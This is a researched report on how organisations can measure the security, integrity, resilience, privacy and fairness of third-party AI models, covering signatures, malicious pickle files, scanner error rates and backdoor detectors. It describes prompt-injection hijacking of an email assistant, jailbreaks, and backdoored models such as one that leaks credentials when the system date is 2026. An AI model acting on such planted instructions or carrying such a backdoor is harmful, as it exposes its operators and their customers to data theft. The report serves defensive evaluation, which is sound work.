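# Measuring the security, integrity, resilience, privacy and fairness of third-party AI models before deployment

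## What a buyer needs to measure, and what it can see

Many organisations build products on AI models that someone else trained. Some download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it behaves. Others use an API, a connection over which they send text to the supplier's servers and get text back, or buy a finished product with a model inside. They all have to decide whether the model is safe to use before they integrate it. Researchers, standards bodies and government institutes have proposed many measurements to help them decide.

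Suppose a bank wants a model to read customer emails, sort them, draft replies and look up account details when a reply needs them. One candidate is an open-weight model, which the bank would download and run on its own machines. The bank would use the other through an API. The bank is the buyer and the model's maker is the supplier, even if the weights are free.

US bank supervisors offer only partial help. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, revised in April 2026 together with two other agencies, covers models from vendors. It acknowledges that a bank may never receive the code, data or methodology behind such a model, but describes it as sound practice for the bank to learn what it can about the design and development data, validate the product and keep monitoring its results. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, so the guidance doesn't cover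 the email reader, and for now the bank has to choose its own measurements. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, repeats the exclusion and announces that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use such models.

### Five properties

Integrity means that the model is the one its supplier made, and that nobody has altered it or given it hidden behaviour. Part of this is easy to measure by checking that the hash of the downloaded file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, matches the one the supplier published. The rest is much harder to measure. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes ordinary software, whose behaviour an engineer can work out by reading it, from trained models, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone.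 A matching hash shows that the bank has the file the supplier published, but not that the file came from the training process the supplier describes, or that it contains no backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

Security is a model's resistance to deliberate attempts to make it break its operator's or developer's rules. The bank, for example, would measure how many of 100 emails with hidden malicious instructions get the assistant to send account data to a stranger.

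Resilience is about how far performance or safe behaviour holds up under attack, faults or ordinary variation in inputs, so measuring it takes two measurements and a subtraction. The bank might ask how many percentage points of sorting accuracy it loses when customers misspell words or switch language halfway through. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, does the same for safe behaviour. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, define a Resilience Gap as

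RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

where NVR is the share of responses that break none of the benchmark's safety rules. Across eight open-weight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% on disguised ones, a gap of 7.57 points. A model that refuses everything has a gap of zero, so the number means little without a measure of whether the model is any use.

Privacy preservation means how little the model reveals about people whose data it has handled. One way to measure it is to test membership inference, in which an attacker guesses from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The result is how much better the attacker does than a coin toss. This matters most to the bank if it plans to train the model further on its own customers' emails.

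Fairness means the model does not treat some groups of people systematically worse than others. The bank could compare how often the model sends complaints to the wrong department for customers writing in a second language and for those writing in their first.

People use these words in very different ways. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes the two by intention, putting hostile acts under security and accidental failures under safety, which would split resilience between them. A buyer who sees a score labelled "security" or "resilience" should find out what the testers did before relying on the label.

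### Harm to the buyer, and misuse by the buyer's users

In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in data that an AI agent reads divert it to an attacker's task. For example, a customer's email might contain a line in white text telling a bank's assistant to forward the last ten statements to an outside address. If the assistant does it, the bank and its customers are harmed. Leaked data and malicious model files, which run an attacker's code on the machine that loads them, also harm the buyer.

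Suppose instead that someone gets help with a weapon from the bank's public chatbot by using a jailbreak, which is input meant to make a model produce what its safeguards should block. That is misuse, and the victims are mostly other people, though the bank has reasons to care, including its reputation. A model can do well on one of these problems and badly on the other.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, covers agent security and safeguards against misuse in separate chapters of its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates an open-weight Chinese model. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried diverted GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often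 than the US models in the comparison. The hijacking result is the relevant one for a buyer whose model will read email and have no public chat window.

Many published "security" scores cover only misuse. Maple and colleagues list "AI security evaluation" as a keyword, but their benchmark excludes agents that use tools, poisoned training data, altered weights and attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions. They state this scope clearly, and it is reasonable. But a bank that read the grade as a general security rating would have evidence about hate speech and weapons and none about hijacked email.

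In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how general the problem is. They listed 507 attack types, mostly from 932 research papers, and sorted them by target. Of these, 377 bypass a model's safety training, 68 hijack a system or its tools, 35 steal information and 27 disrupt service. They then checked which attacks the main public benchmarks test. HarmBench tests only safety bypass. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test hijacking and data theft through planted instructions, and neither overlaps with HarmBench. None of the six benchmarks in the audit tests service disruption. The counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, which may differ from what criminals do, and private test suites could fill some of the gaps. But the lack of overlap doesn't depend on the counts, because Iyer and colleagues established it by reading the benchmarks' documentation.

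A good score on one kind of harm can be badly misleading about the other. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tested the same safety filter, which checks an agent's actions before they take effect, on both. It caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, a benchmark of agents helping with crimes against third parties, but only 4 of 27 hijacking tasks in AgentDojo (14.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.9% to 32.5%). This is one filter and a small sample. The filter missed most of the hijacking tasks because its hand-written rules fitted AgentHarm's tools but not AgentDojo's. Harm to the buyer does not seem to be much harder to spot in itself, since a general-purpose language model without such rules scored 62.7% and 59.3% on the two benchmarks.

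Zhang and Jiang also point out that no general benchmark can define a breach for every organisation, because forwarding an email to an outside address is routine for one and a breach for another. To test for breaches, the bank has to write down which data is its own, whom it trusts with each kind, and what the agent may do without asking.

### What goes into a test score

Every security score depends on a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, maintains a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Vassilev's slides on the taxonomy classify attackers by goal, capability and knowledge. The attacker's goal is to break availability, cause incorrect output, learn private information or misuse the system.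 NIST calls causing incorrect output an "integrity violation", a term unrelated to whether the model file is genuine. Capabilities include control over the training data, the model or the source code, and the ability to send queries. For the bank, a sensible starting point is a stranger who can send any number of emails but cannot see the replies the assistant drafts internally.

A test also needs a judge to decide whether each response counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and the choice affects the result. In its misuse tests, CAISI had models grade whether each response complied fully, and separately measured how much relevant detail it contained, because a model can appear to comply without providing anything useful. Jailbreaks often lowered the level of detail in GLM-5.2's responses. Judges also make errors; Maple and colleagues found that theirs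 tended to mark safe responses as unsafe.

The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved, under a stated number of attempts. People often leave out the number of attempts, but it matters because an attacker who can send emails for free will try more than once. If an attack works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 hijacking attempts on 13 leading models, and found at least one successful attack against every model. The models still differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, so a buyer can use that difference to compare them.

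To judge a detector, such as a backdoor scanner or a filter on an agent's actions, a buyer needs two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Zhang and Jiang tested their filter on 450 scenarios that they built themselves, and it had a true positive rate of 75.3% and a false positive rate of 3.3%. When real attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can overwhelm the staff who check the alerts. If the bank's assistant took 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them were harmful, a filter with those rates would catch seven or eight of the ten and raise about 330 false alarms, so roughly one alert in 45 would be real.

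### The model and the system around it

The bank's customers will use the model only as part of a larger system. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes the components that usually surround a model: input and output filters, a retrieval step that fetches company documents and adds them to the prompt, and servers that control who may send requests. Each component can fail or be attacked separately. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) lists similar components for a meeting summariser and adds any later training that specialised the model.

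A test result applies to the set-up that was tested. CAISI tested the US models for hijacking and misuse with the suppliers' own filters switched on, as the public gets them. It tested GLM-5.2 and two other Chinese models without added filters, as a buyer would have them after downloading the weights. The results fairly reflect what each buyer receives, but part of any difference between the two groups may come from the filters rather than the models. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own API might give different results, particularly on security and safeguards. The bank should ask for scores from the set-up it intends to run, or run the tests itself.

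### What each level of access allows

What the bank can measure depends on what the supplier lets it see.

| What the buyer has | What it can test | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's documents only | Whether the claims are specific and consistent with one another | Whether any of them are true of this model |
| API access | Attack success, accuracy on altered inputs, gaps between groups, leaks in responses | What is in the files; whether the supplier will serve the same model next month |
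| Downloaded weights | The same, plus file scans, hashes, internal signals and the effect of further training | What data the model learned from |
| Weights and training data | The same, plus searches for poisoned or personal records and for leaked test questions | How the model behaves on inputs that nobody tried |

The two main kinds of supplier document are the model card, which reports performance and intended uses, and the AI bill of materials, which records components and their origins. Sheh and Geappen compare the first to the nutrition label on food and the second to the ingredients list. Both are useful, but neither tests the product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs, as the minimum for an audit because it yields evidence about the actual system.

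*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that this minimum falls short. White-box access, to weights and internal signals, allows stronger attacks and closer study of how the model works. Outside-the-box access, to documentation, code and training data, helps testers decide where to look. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add a middle level, grey-box, which includes the probabilities that the model assigned to each piece of its output. A tester can use these to estimate how often a model would give a certain answer, instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. They also give the main reason to want more than an API: sampling cannot cover the vast space of possible inputs, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are designed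 to have no effect until the trigger appears.

Charnock and colleagues focus on outside evaluators of leading AI companies, and even those evaluators often get little access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but two organisations that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had less than a week. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide whether to grant access beyond an API. An ordinary bank probably has even less bargaining power.

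An open-weight model avoids much of this. The bank can scan the files, run white-box tests and keep the version it tested indefinitely. With an API, the supplier can change the model after the bank has tested it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. One narrow task is weak evidence of the model's overall quality, but a buyer who had relied on the earlier figure would have been wrong. However, a bank that downloads the weights has to build its own filters, and anyone who controls the weights can remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. White-box access doesn't usually include the training data either, so the bank may not be able to find out whose records the model learned from, whichever candidate it picks.

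### What practitioners find hard to test

Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) begin *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* by objecting that an existing international standard for AI quality mixes properties of a whole system with properties of the model component, which leaves a team that has only the component with items it cannot test. They sorted 163 published quality attributes into groups, kept those that can be tested on the component alone, and ended with 30. They then surveyed practitioners at a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial organisation in August and September 2025, and received 22 complete responses.

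Respondents rated resistance as the hardest of the 30 to test, followed by resilience. Lewis and colleagues define resistance as the ability to "safeguard against malicious purposes", which is close to security as defined above. Their definition of resilience is narrower than the one above, covering acceptable service under technical difficulties. An open question about what people test or should test drew 128 answers. Accuracy made up about 19% of them, while fairness came up twice and privacy once.

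The difficulty ratings come from 22 invited people, more than half of whom had at most read about quality attributes, so they cannot establish what the industry as a whole thinks. They are also opinions about testing rather than measurements of it. The ranking is still plausible. A tester can measure accuracy or response time on a fixed set of examples, but the result of a resistance test also depends on how good the attacker is and how long they keep trying.

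## Checking a model's files and origin

If the bank picks the open-weight candidate, then before running the model it can check where the files came from and whether loading them would run somebody else's code. It can't check either for the API candidate, because it never sees the files.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Comparing hashes works because changing even one bit of a file changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. But the bank has to get the supplier's hash from a source it can trust, because an attacker who can replace the model on a download page can usually replace the hash printed beside it too.

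A digital signature mostly fixes this. The supplier signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A model usually consists of several files, so the signing software computes a hash for each one and lists the paths and hashes in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The supplier then signs the manifest. NVIDIA signs its own models this way, using a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), so that a single check covers the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. To verify a model, the bank recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

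The check must also confirm who signed the model. Suppliers can sign through Sigstore, a free public service that issues a short-lived certificate linking the signing key to an online account. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the service accepts a valid login from a trusted provider as proof that the signer owns the account. It records every certificate in a public log so that account owners can spot certificates they didn't request. IBM asks users of its Granite models to require a signature from one particular IBM address. Without that requirement, the check offers little protection, because an impostor can produce a valid signature with their own account. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) mentions a demonstration in which someone altered a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name.

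A valid signature shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it isn't evidence that the model behaves well. A supplier can validly sign a model that gives bad advice or has a backdoor the supplier doesn't know about. Chaudhuri and colleagues also distinguish the publisher, who uploads a model, from the trainer, who ran the job that produced it. If only the publisher signs, the signature doesn't cover anything that happened between training and upload.

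A provenance attestation is a signed record of how someone made the model, including the system that ran the training and, ideally, the code and data that went in. For ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes test such a record by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this doesn't work for trained models because small differences in rounding and in the order of operations add up over millions of training steps, so two honest runs give different weights. An attacker who controls the training cluster can therefore produce a backdoored model with a valid attestation, and repeating the training elsewhere wouldn't show whether the model had been tampered with. The bank has to trust whoever signed the attestation. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using hashes to check the repeatable steps, such as data preprocessing and format conversion,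 so that only the training itself has to be taken on trust.

Attestations for models are also still limited. Chaudhuri and colleagues, writing about Google's efforts, say that strict attestation is harder for models than for other software because training is long, expensive and difficult to isolate. OpenSSF still wants to add details such as training data sources and hardware to its signature format.

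An AI bill of materials provides some of the same information, but it often relies on the supplier's claims. Sharif, in an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for such lists, record a model's lineage without verifying it cryptographically. Cesarano and Monperrus add that each list describes one item and doesn't link it to the others. In 2023 researchers found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators, and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could automate the withdrawals because no software linked the dataset to the models descended from it.

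### Files that run code when loaded

Some model formats, such as Safetensors and GGUF, hold only data. Pickle, a Python format, holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and a small interpreter carries them out when someone loads the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds of instruction that can do damage: importing a function, calling it, and altering objects that already exist. Harmless files also use these instructions to rebuild the model, but the imported function can be one that runs operating-system commands. Loading the model then runs the attacker's commands, even if the bank never sends it a prompt.

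Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, in the year to June 2026. They found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) found a Hugging Face upload that posed as a language model with about 300 MB of weights. The file was only 10.2 kB, and loading it gave a remote server control of the machine. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners had caught it. Checking the file size would have raised suspicion.

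The simplest defence is to accept only file formats that store data and no code. If a supplier offers only pickle files, the bank can use a restricted loader, which imports only functions on an approved list, or scan the file before loading it.

### What scanners miss and what they flag by mistake

Most scanners read the instructions in a model file without running them and compare the function names with lists of dangerous or approved ones. They can miss attacks and flag harmless models, because both can use the same functions. Ali and Case built ModelShield, which instead loads and runs the model in a separate process and monitors its requests to the operating system. They compared it with existing tools on 84 files labelled malicious and 252 harmless ones.

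| Tool | Approach | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Reads the file | 79 (94.0%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelScan | Reads the file | 75 (89.3%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelAudit | Reads the file | 82 (97.6%) | 91 (36.1%) |
| Fickling | Reads the file | 2 (2.4%) | 252 (100%) |
| PickleBall | Restricts loading | 84 (100%) | 51 (20.2%) |
| ModelShield | Runs the file | 47 (56.0%) | 0 (0%) |

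ModelShield missed 37 files, but 23 of them only did something harmless when run, such as printing a message, and one contained no attack. Ali and Case argue that none of the 37 was a classification error, since the tool never observed malicious behaviour and let it pass. That is fair for the harmless demonstrations. But four of the missed files targeted Windows while the test machine ran Linux, and those would matter to a bank that runs Windows.

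The share of malicious files in this benchmark is also far higher than a buyer would find on a public site. Ali and Case ran the file-reading scanners on 10,000 real uploads, and the scanners together flagged 565. Manual inspection confirmed that 8 of these, about one in 71, were malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight. The inspection covered only flagged files, so the number of malicious uploads that every tool missed is unknown.

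False alarm rates can differ a lot between tests of the same scanner. Qin and colleagues built a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, on which PickleScan flagged 28.7% of the harmless files it could read, compared with 6.3% in Ali and Case's test. The new benchmark includes the 252 harmless files from Ali and Case's test. Based on Qin and colleagues' figures, PickleScan flagged about 95 of these shared files in their test but only 16 in the other, so the choice of files can't be the whole explanation. The teams may have used different versions of PickleScan, or only one may have counted warnings about unknown functions as flags.

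Files that a scanner can't read can also make its results misleading. Qin and colleagues leave these files out of their error rates and report them separately as a gap in coverage. ModelScan read only 833 of the 1,051 files and missed 7 of the 83 malicious ones among them, a miss rate of 8.4%. Counting the nine malicious files it couldn't read as misses raises the rate to 17.4% (16 of 92). *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labelled malicious test files "Safe" after researchers uploaded them in a format that none of the site's scanners supported.

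A useful scan report includes the counts used to calculate its percentages: malicious files caught and missed, harmless files flagged and cleared, and files the scanner could not read. It also specifies the scanner's version and which warnings count as a flag.

Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, traces how the file would use each suspicious function and asks a language model whether that looks like an attack. It caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, averaged over three runs. But the result depends on the language model, and with GPT-4.1-nano DITTO missed 24 of the 92. An attacker could also plant text in the file to mislead the language model, and Qin and colleagues report only preliminary tests of this. Both teams tested their own tools, so independent results would be worth more. DITTO takes about four seconds per file and ModelShield typically about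 twelve, so a bank comparing a few models can easily run several scanners and have someone check every flag.

### Ranking provenance from 0 to 3

Evidence about a model's origin is harder to quantify than scanner results, which are counts. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) uses ranks. An assessor looks at the available records and scores a model's provenance 0 if it is untracked, 1 if the supplier only states it, 2 if it is documented and 3 if it has a cryptographic signature. The rubric has 62 such scales. The scale for released hashes runs from none, to hashes only, to signed hashes, to signed hashes with provenance in a registry. The scale for software bills of materials runs from absent, to manual, to automated, to automated and signed.

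This is a sensible way to make assessors look at the same evidence and record what they find. The rank measures how good the evidence of a model's origin is, so a model with a backdoor can score 3.

Averaging the ranks can mislead because the rubric only puts them in order. The step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3. Suppose supplier A scores 3 for provenance and 0 for its bill of materials, while supplier B scores 2 for both. B has the higher average, 2 to 1.5. If the top rank were numbered 5 instead of 3, the ranks would stay in the same order, but A would have the higher average, 2.5 to 2, on the same evidence.

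Huang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem. They take the lowest rank when a defence needs several controls, and the highest when the controls can substitute for one another. Neither operation depends on the spacing between ranks. This gives each of 54 attack techniques a feasibility rank from 0 to 3.

Huang and colleagues also multiply feasibility by impact and add up the results, but they call this total a heuristic and treat it as secondary. Their figures for KServe, an open-source system for serving models, show why. When they raised a set of its controls to the top rank on paper, the total fell from 198 to 184, but the number of techniques at the highest feasibility stayed at 19. The total also depends on the rules chosen. When they made every relevant control essential, all five projects they studied got the worst possible total, both before and after the improvements.

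### Where flagged models end up

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied whether developers use models that a scanner has flagged. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models listed as of January 2026 in Insights DB, a database from the security company Protect AI. The flags cover code that runs when a model is loaded, unsafe operations while it is in use, and hidden changes to its architecture. The researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the models' exact names, and used Hugging Face's records to find fine-tuned versions, made by training a flagged model further.

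Code in 5,040 repositories mentioned 3,757 of the models (22.1%) a total of 21,313 times. Developers had fine-tuned 136 flagged models into 419 new ones, 43 of which scanners had also flagged. Repositories that mention flagged models also produced 185 software packages, mostly container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. System owners could therefore end up running a flagged model they never chose.

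To see how developers load these models, Nguyen and colleagues converted 1,156 non-test Python files into graphs of how data and decisions flow through the code. They then used an algorithm to find the most frequent structures around the model's name, which yielded 195 patterns. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash, signature or origin. Some included a test before loading, but only for practical matters such as whether a saved copy already existed. For models with known flags, they found 553 places where code loaded a file in a way that left it open to the flagged problem. In 533 of these, the problem was code that runs on loading, and in 261 of those 533 the developer had omitted or switched off an available safeguard.

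The study found no checks, but its method would probably miss some. It searched for frequent patterns, so it wouldn't return rare ones. Nguyen and colleagues also discarded most text strings from the graphs. Developers use a text string to pin a model to one exact version, so the data may not show that precaution. A company might also verify models in a separate system before this code runs. The study is evidence that checks are uncommon at the point of loading, but weaker evidence about whether organisations check elsewhere.

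A bigger limitation, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the study relies on one scanning service's flags. The flagged model with the most fine-tuned versions, 100 of the 419, was Ultralytics/YOLO11, an image-recognition model. Qin and colleagues examined a file from this model and judged the file harmless. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling had all flagged a function used to reassemble the model. It is therefore safer to call the 16,977 models "flagged" than "vulnerable". The most frequently mentioned of them is a Hugging Face test model, which developers mainly use in automated testing.

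A model's name in a repository doesn't show that anyone ran the model or that an attack took place. But the search missed private code, other model-sharing sites and names that a program assembles as it runs, so the true number of flagged models in use could be higher.

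## Testing model weights for hidden backdoors

An open-weight model can have a valid signature, load without running any code and still contain a backdoor, because the backdoor is hidden among the billions of ordinary-looking numbers in its weights. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that does its normal work but, when the system date is in 2026, makes an extra tool call that sends credentials to an attacker. Tests run with the system date set to 2025 would not have revealed this behavior.

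Ordinary testing finds a backdoor only if a tester happens to use its trigger. Researchers have therefore built detectors that look for traces of a backdoor in the model's weights, internal signals or output text.

### How researchers score a detector

Researchers test a detector on models they have trained themselves, so they know which ones have backdoors. They train some models on data that pairs a trigger with bad behaviour, and others on data without that pairing. They check that the planted backdoors work and then run the detector on all the models. This gives a true positive rate, or detection rate, for the backdoored models and a false positive rate for the clean ones.

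Both rates depend on a threshold, because most detectors produce a suspicion score rather than a yes or no. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(backdoored score > clean score) + ½ P(scores equal)

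Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean models scores of 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, and the backdoored model has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1.

The bank can't tell from a high AUROC where to set the threshold. If every backdoored model scored 0.7 and every clean one 0.6, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a bank that rejected any model that scored above 0.5 would reject them all.

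The bank should also check whether the detector classifies models or inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports an AUROC above 99% for a simple classifier that uses a model's internal signals to separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones. Researchers already knew that the model had a backdoor. Such a classifier could be useful for monitoring a model in operation, but the 99% figure doesn't measure how well it can determine whether a model has a backdoor.

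### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out whether anyone could detect backdoors, which it calls trojans, in finished models. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models include image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models of up to 9 billion parameters.

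In each round, the research teams got a public set of example models and submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on hidden models without a network connection. Nobody could look at the test models and adjust a detector by hand, so the results are stronger evidence than a team's test of its own tool. Later rounds had fewer examples, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored model, because a real buyer wouldn't have hundreds.

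The programme had to change its main metric from cross-entropy to AUROC along the way. Cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% chance of being backdoored, the penalty is −ln(0.1), about 2.3, and if it gives a 100% chance, the penalty is infinite. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and some capped them to avoid the worst penalties. The organisers chose AUROC to reward telling clean and backdoored models apart, although a buyer who wants to act on a probability needs it to be well calibrated.

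False positives were a problem throughout. In an analysis of the first 12 rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean test models (7.3%) were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors, with the share ranging from 1% to 14% by round. Because detectors often made mistakes on the same clean models, agreement between several of them is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it looks. Combining detectors from different teams still helped in the two rounds where Reese and colleagues tried it.

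Some of these false alarms may point to real weaknesses. A clean model can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such cases "natural" trojans. Flagging one as tampering is an error, but the flag may still be useful to a bank that wants to know whether an outsider can make the model fail.

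The teams mostly used two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the teams had reference models to compare with, but it got much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs far more computation, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took a lot of work.

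Only a small part of this evidence applies to the bank's email reader, because just 194 of the models, about 1%, came from the rounds on large language models. The report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge because they have too many possible inputs and their triggers are too subtle for traditional detection.

Removing a backdoor is also an unsolved problem. The methods that the teams tried can weaken a backdoor, but the defender can't be sure that nothing is left. These methods also usually reduce accuracy, even if the model was clean. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from deleting parts of backdoored language models. For a backdoor that turns off refusals, deleting half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the success rate from about 21% to 10%. It also lowered the models' scores on a general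 knowledge test to about three quarters of their original level. After heavy deletion, a backdoor that makes answers hostile in tone worked more often than before, while the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test. If the bank finds a backdoor, it should probably pick another model rather than try to repair this one.

### The Haystack scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner at Microsoft that tries to recover the trigger itself. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

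1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of these may repeat training examples, trigger included.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and measures the model's reaction. A trigger tends to make the answers less varied and less like the usual ones, and the model processes it almost separately from the question.
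4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount. If one does, it flags the model.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed hostile sentence (88%), and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. It missed five of the fixed-sentence backdoors because either step 2 failed to pick out the trigger or step 3 ranked other text above it. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

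These results are good, but they cover a narrow set of backdoors. The 41 models differ in size and training method, but they all have the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, half of the training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. The clean sample is also small, with only 13 models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. One of the 13 came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

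Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files, so it can't check the candidate model that the bank would access through an API. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a broader defence.

Detectors can also do worse outside their developers' own tests. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026), an earlier detector called ICLScan had precision and recall near 1.000 in its developers' tests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on 36 of their own backdoored models, it caught only 13, even though they gave it the exact sentence that the backdoor produces. Their own scanner caught 31. The comparison may favor their scanner because they built the test models themselves, and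 it might also do worse on models built by others.

A test from September 2026 suggests that this could happen. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted backdoors that respond to a subject or a tone instead of a fixed phrase. One answers obsessive Harry Potter fans with a quote from the villain Voldemort. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. When they checked one such model for memorised examples, only one of 512 unprompted outputs related to the planted backdoor. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model and task.

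This tested the scanner's premise on one backdoor, not the full scanner. But the scanner's second step looks for recurring text, so it would probably discard a single relevant output in 512. The test also changed both the kind of trigger and the share of poisoned examples, so it can't show which change made the difference.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a detector that doesn't depend on memorisation. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal signals on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. Across eight planted backdoors, prompts related to the trigger ranked much higher than would be expected by chance. But a person still has to read the list and notice what the top prompts have in common. The method also needs some prompts that are fairly close to the trigger, and the researchers had specified a few of those themselves.

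### Does the tester have to know what to look for?

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, but the LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. Models are full of harmless behaviour that works like a backdoor. For example, if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, and a scanner that looks for any phrase with a large effect would flag that phrase too.

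The two positions differ less than they seem to. The Haystack scanner can search for candidates without a description of the behaviour, but its last step uses a measure suited to a particular kind of harm. For the hostile sentence it measures how similar the answers are, and for insecure code it counts vulnerabilities. To find a backdoor that leaks account data, the bank would probably need a third measure. This is feasible because the bank has to define what counts as a breach anyway to test for hijacking.

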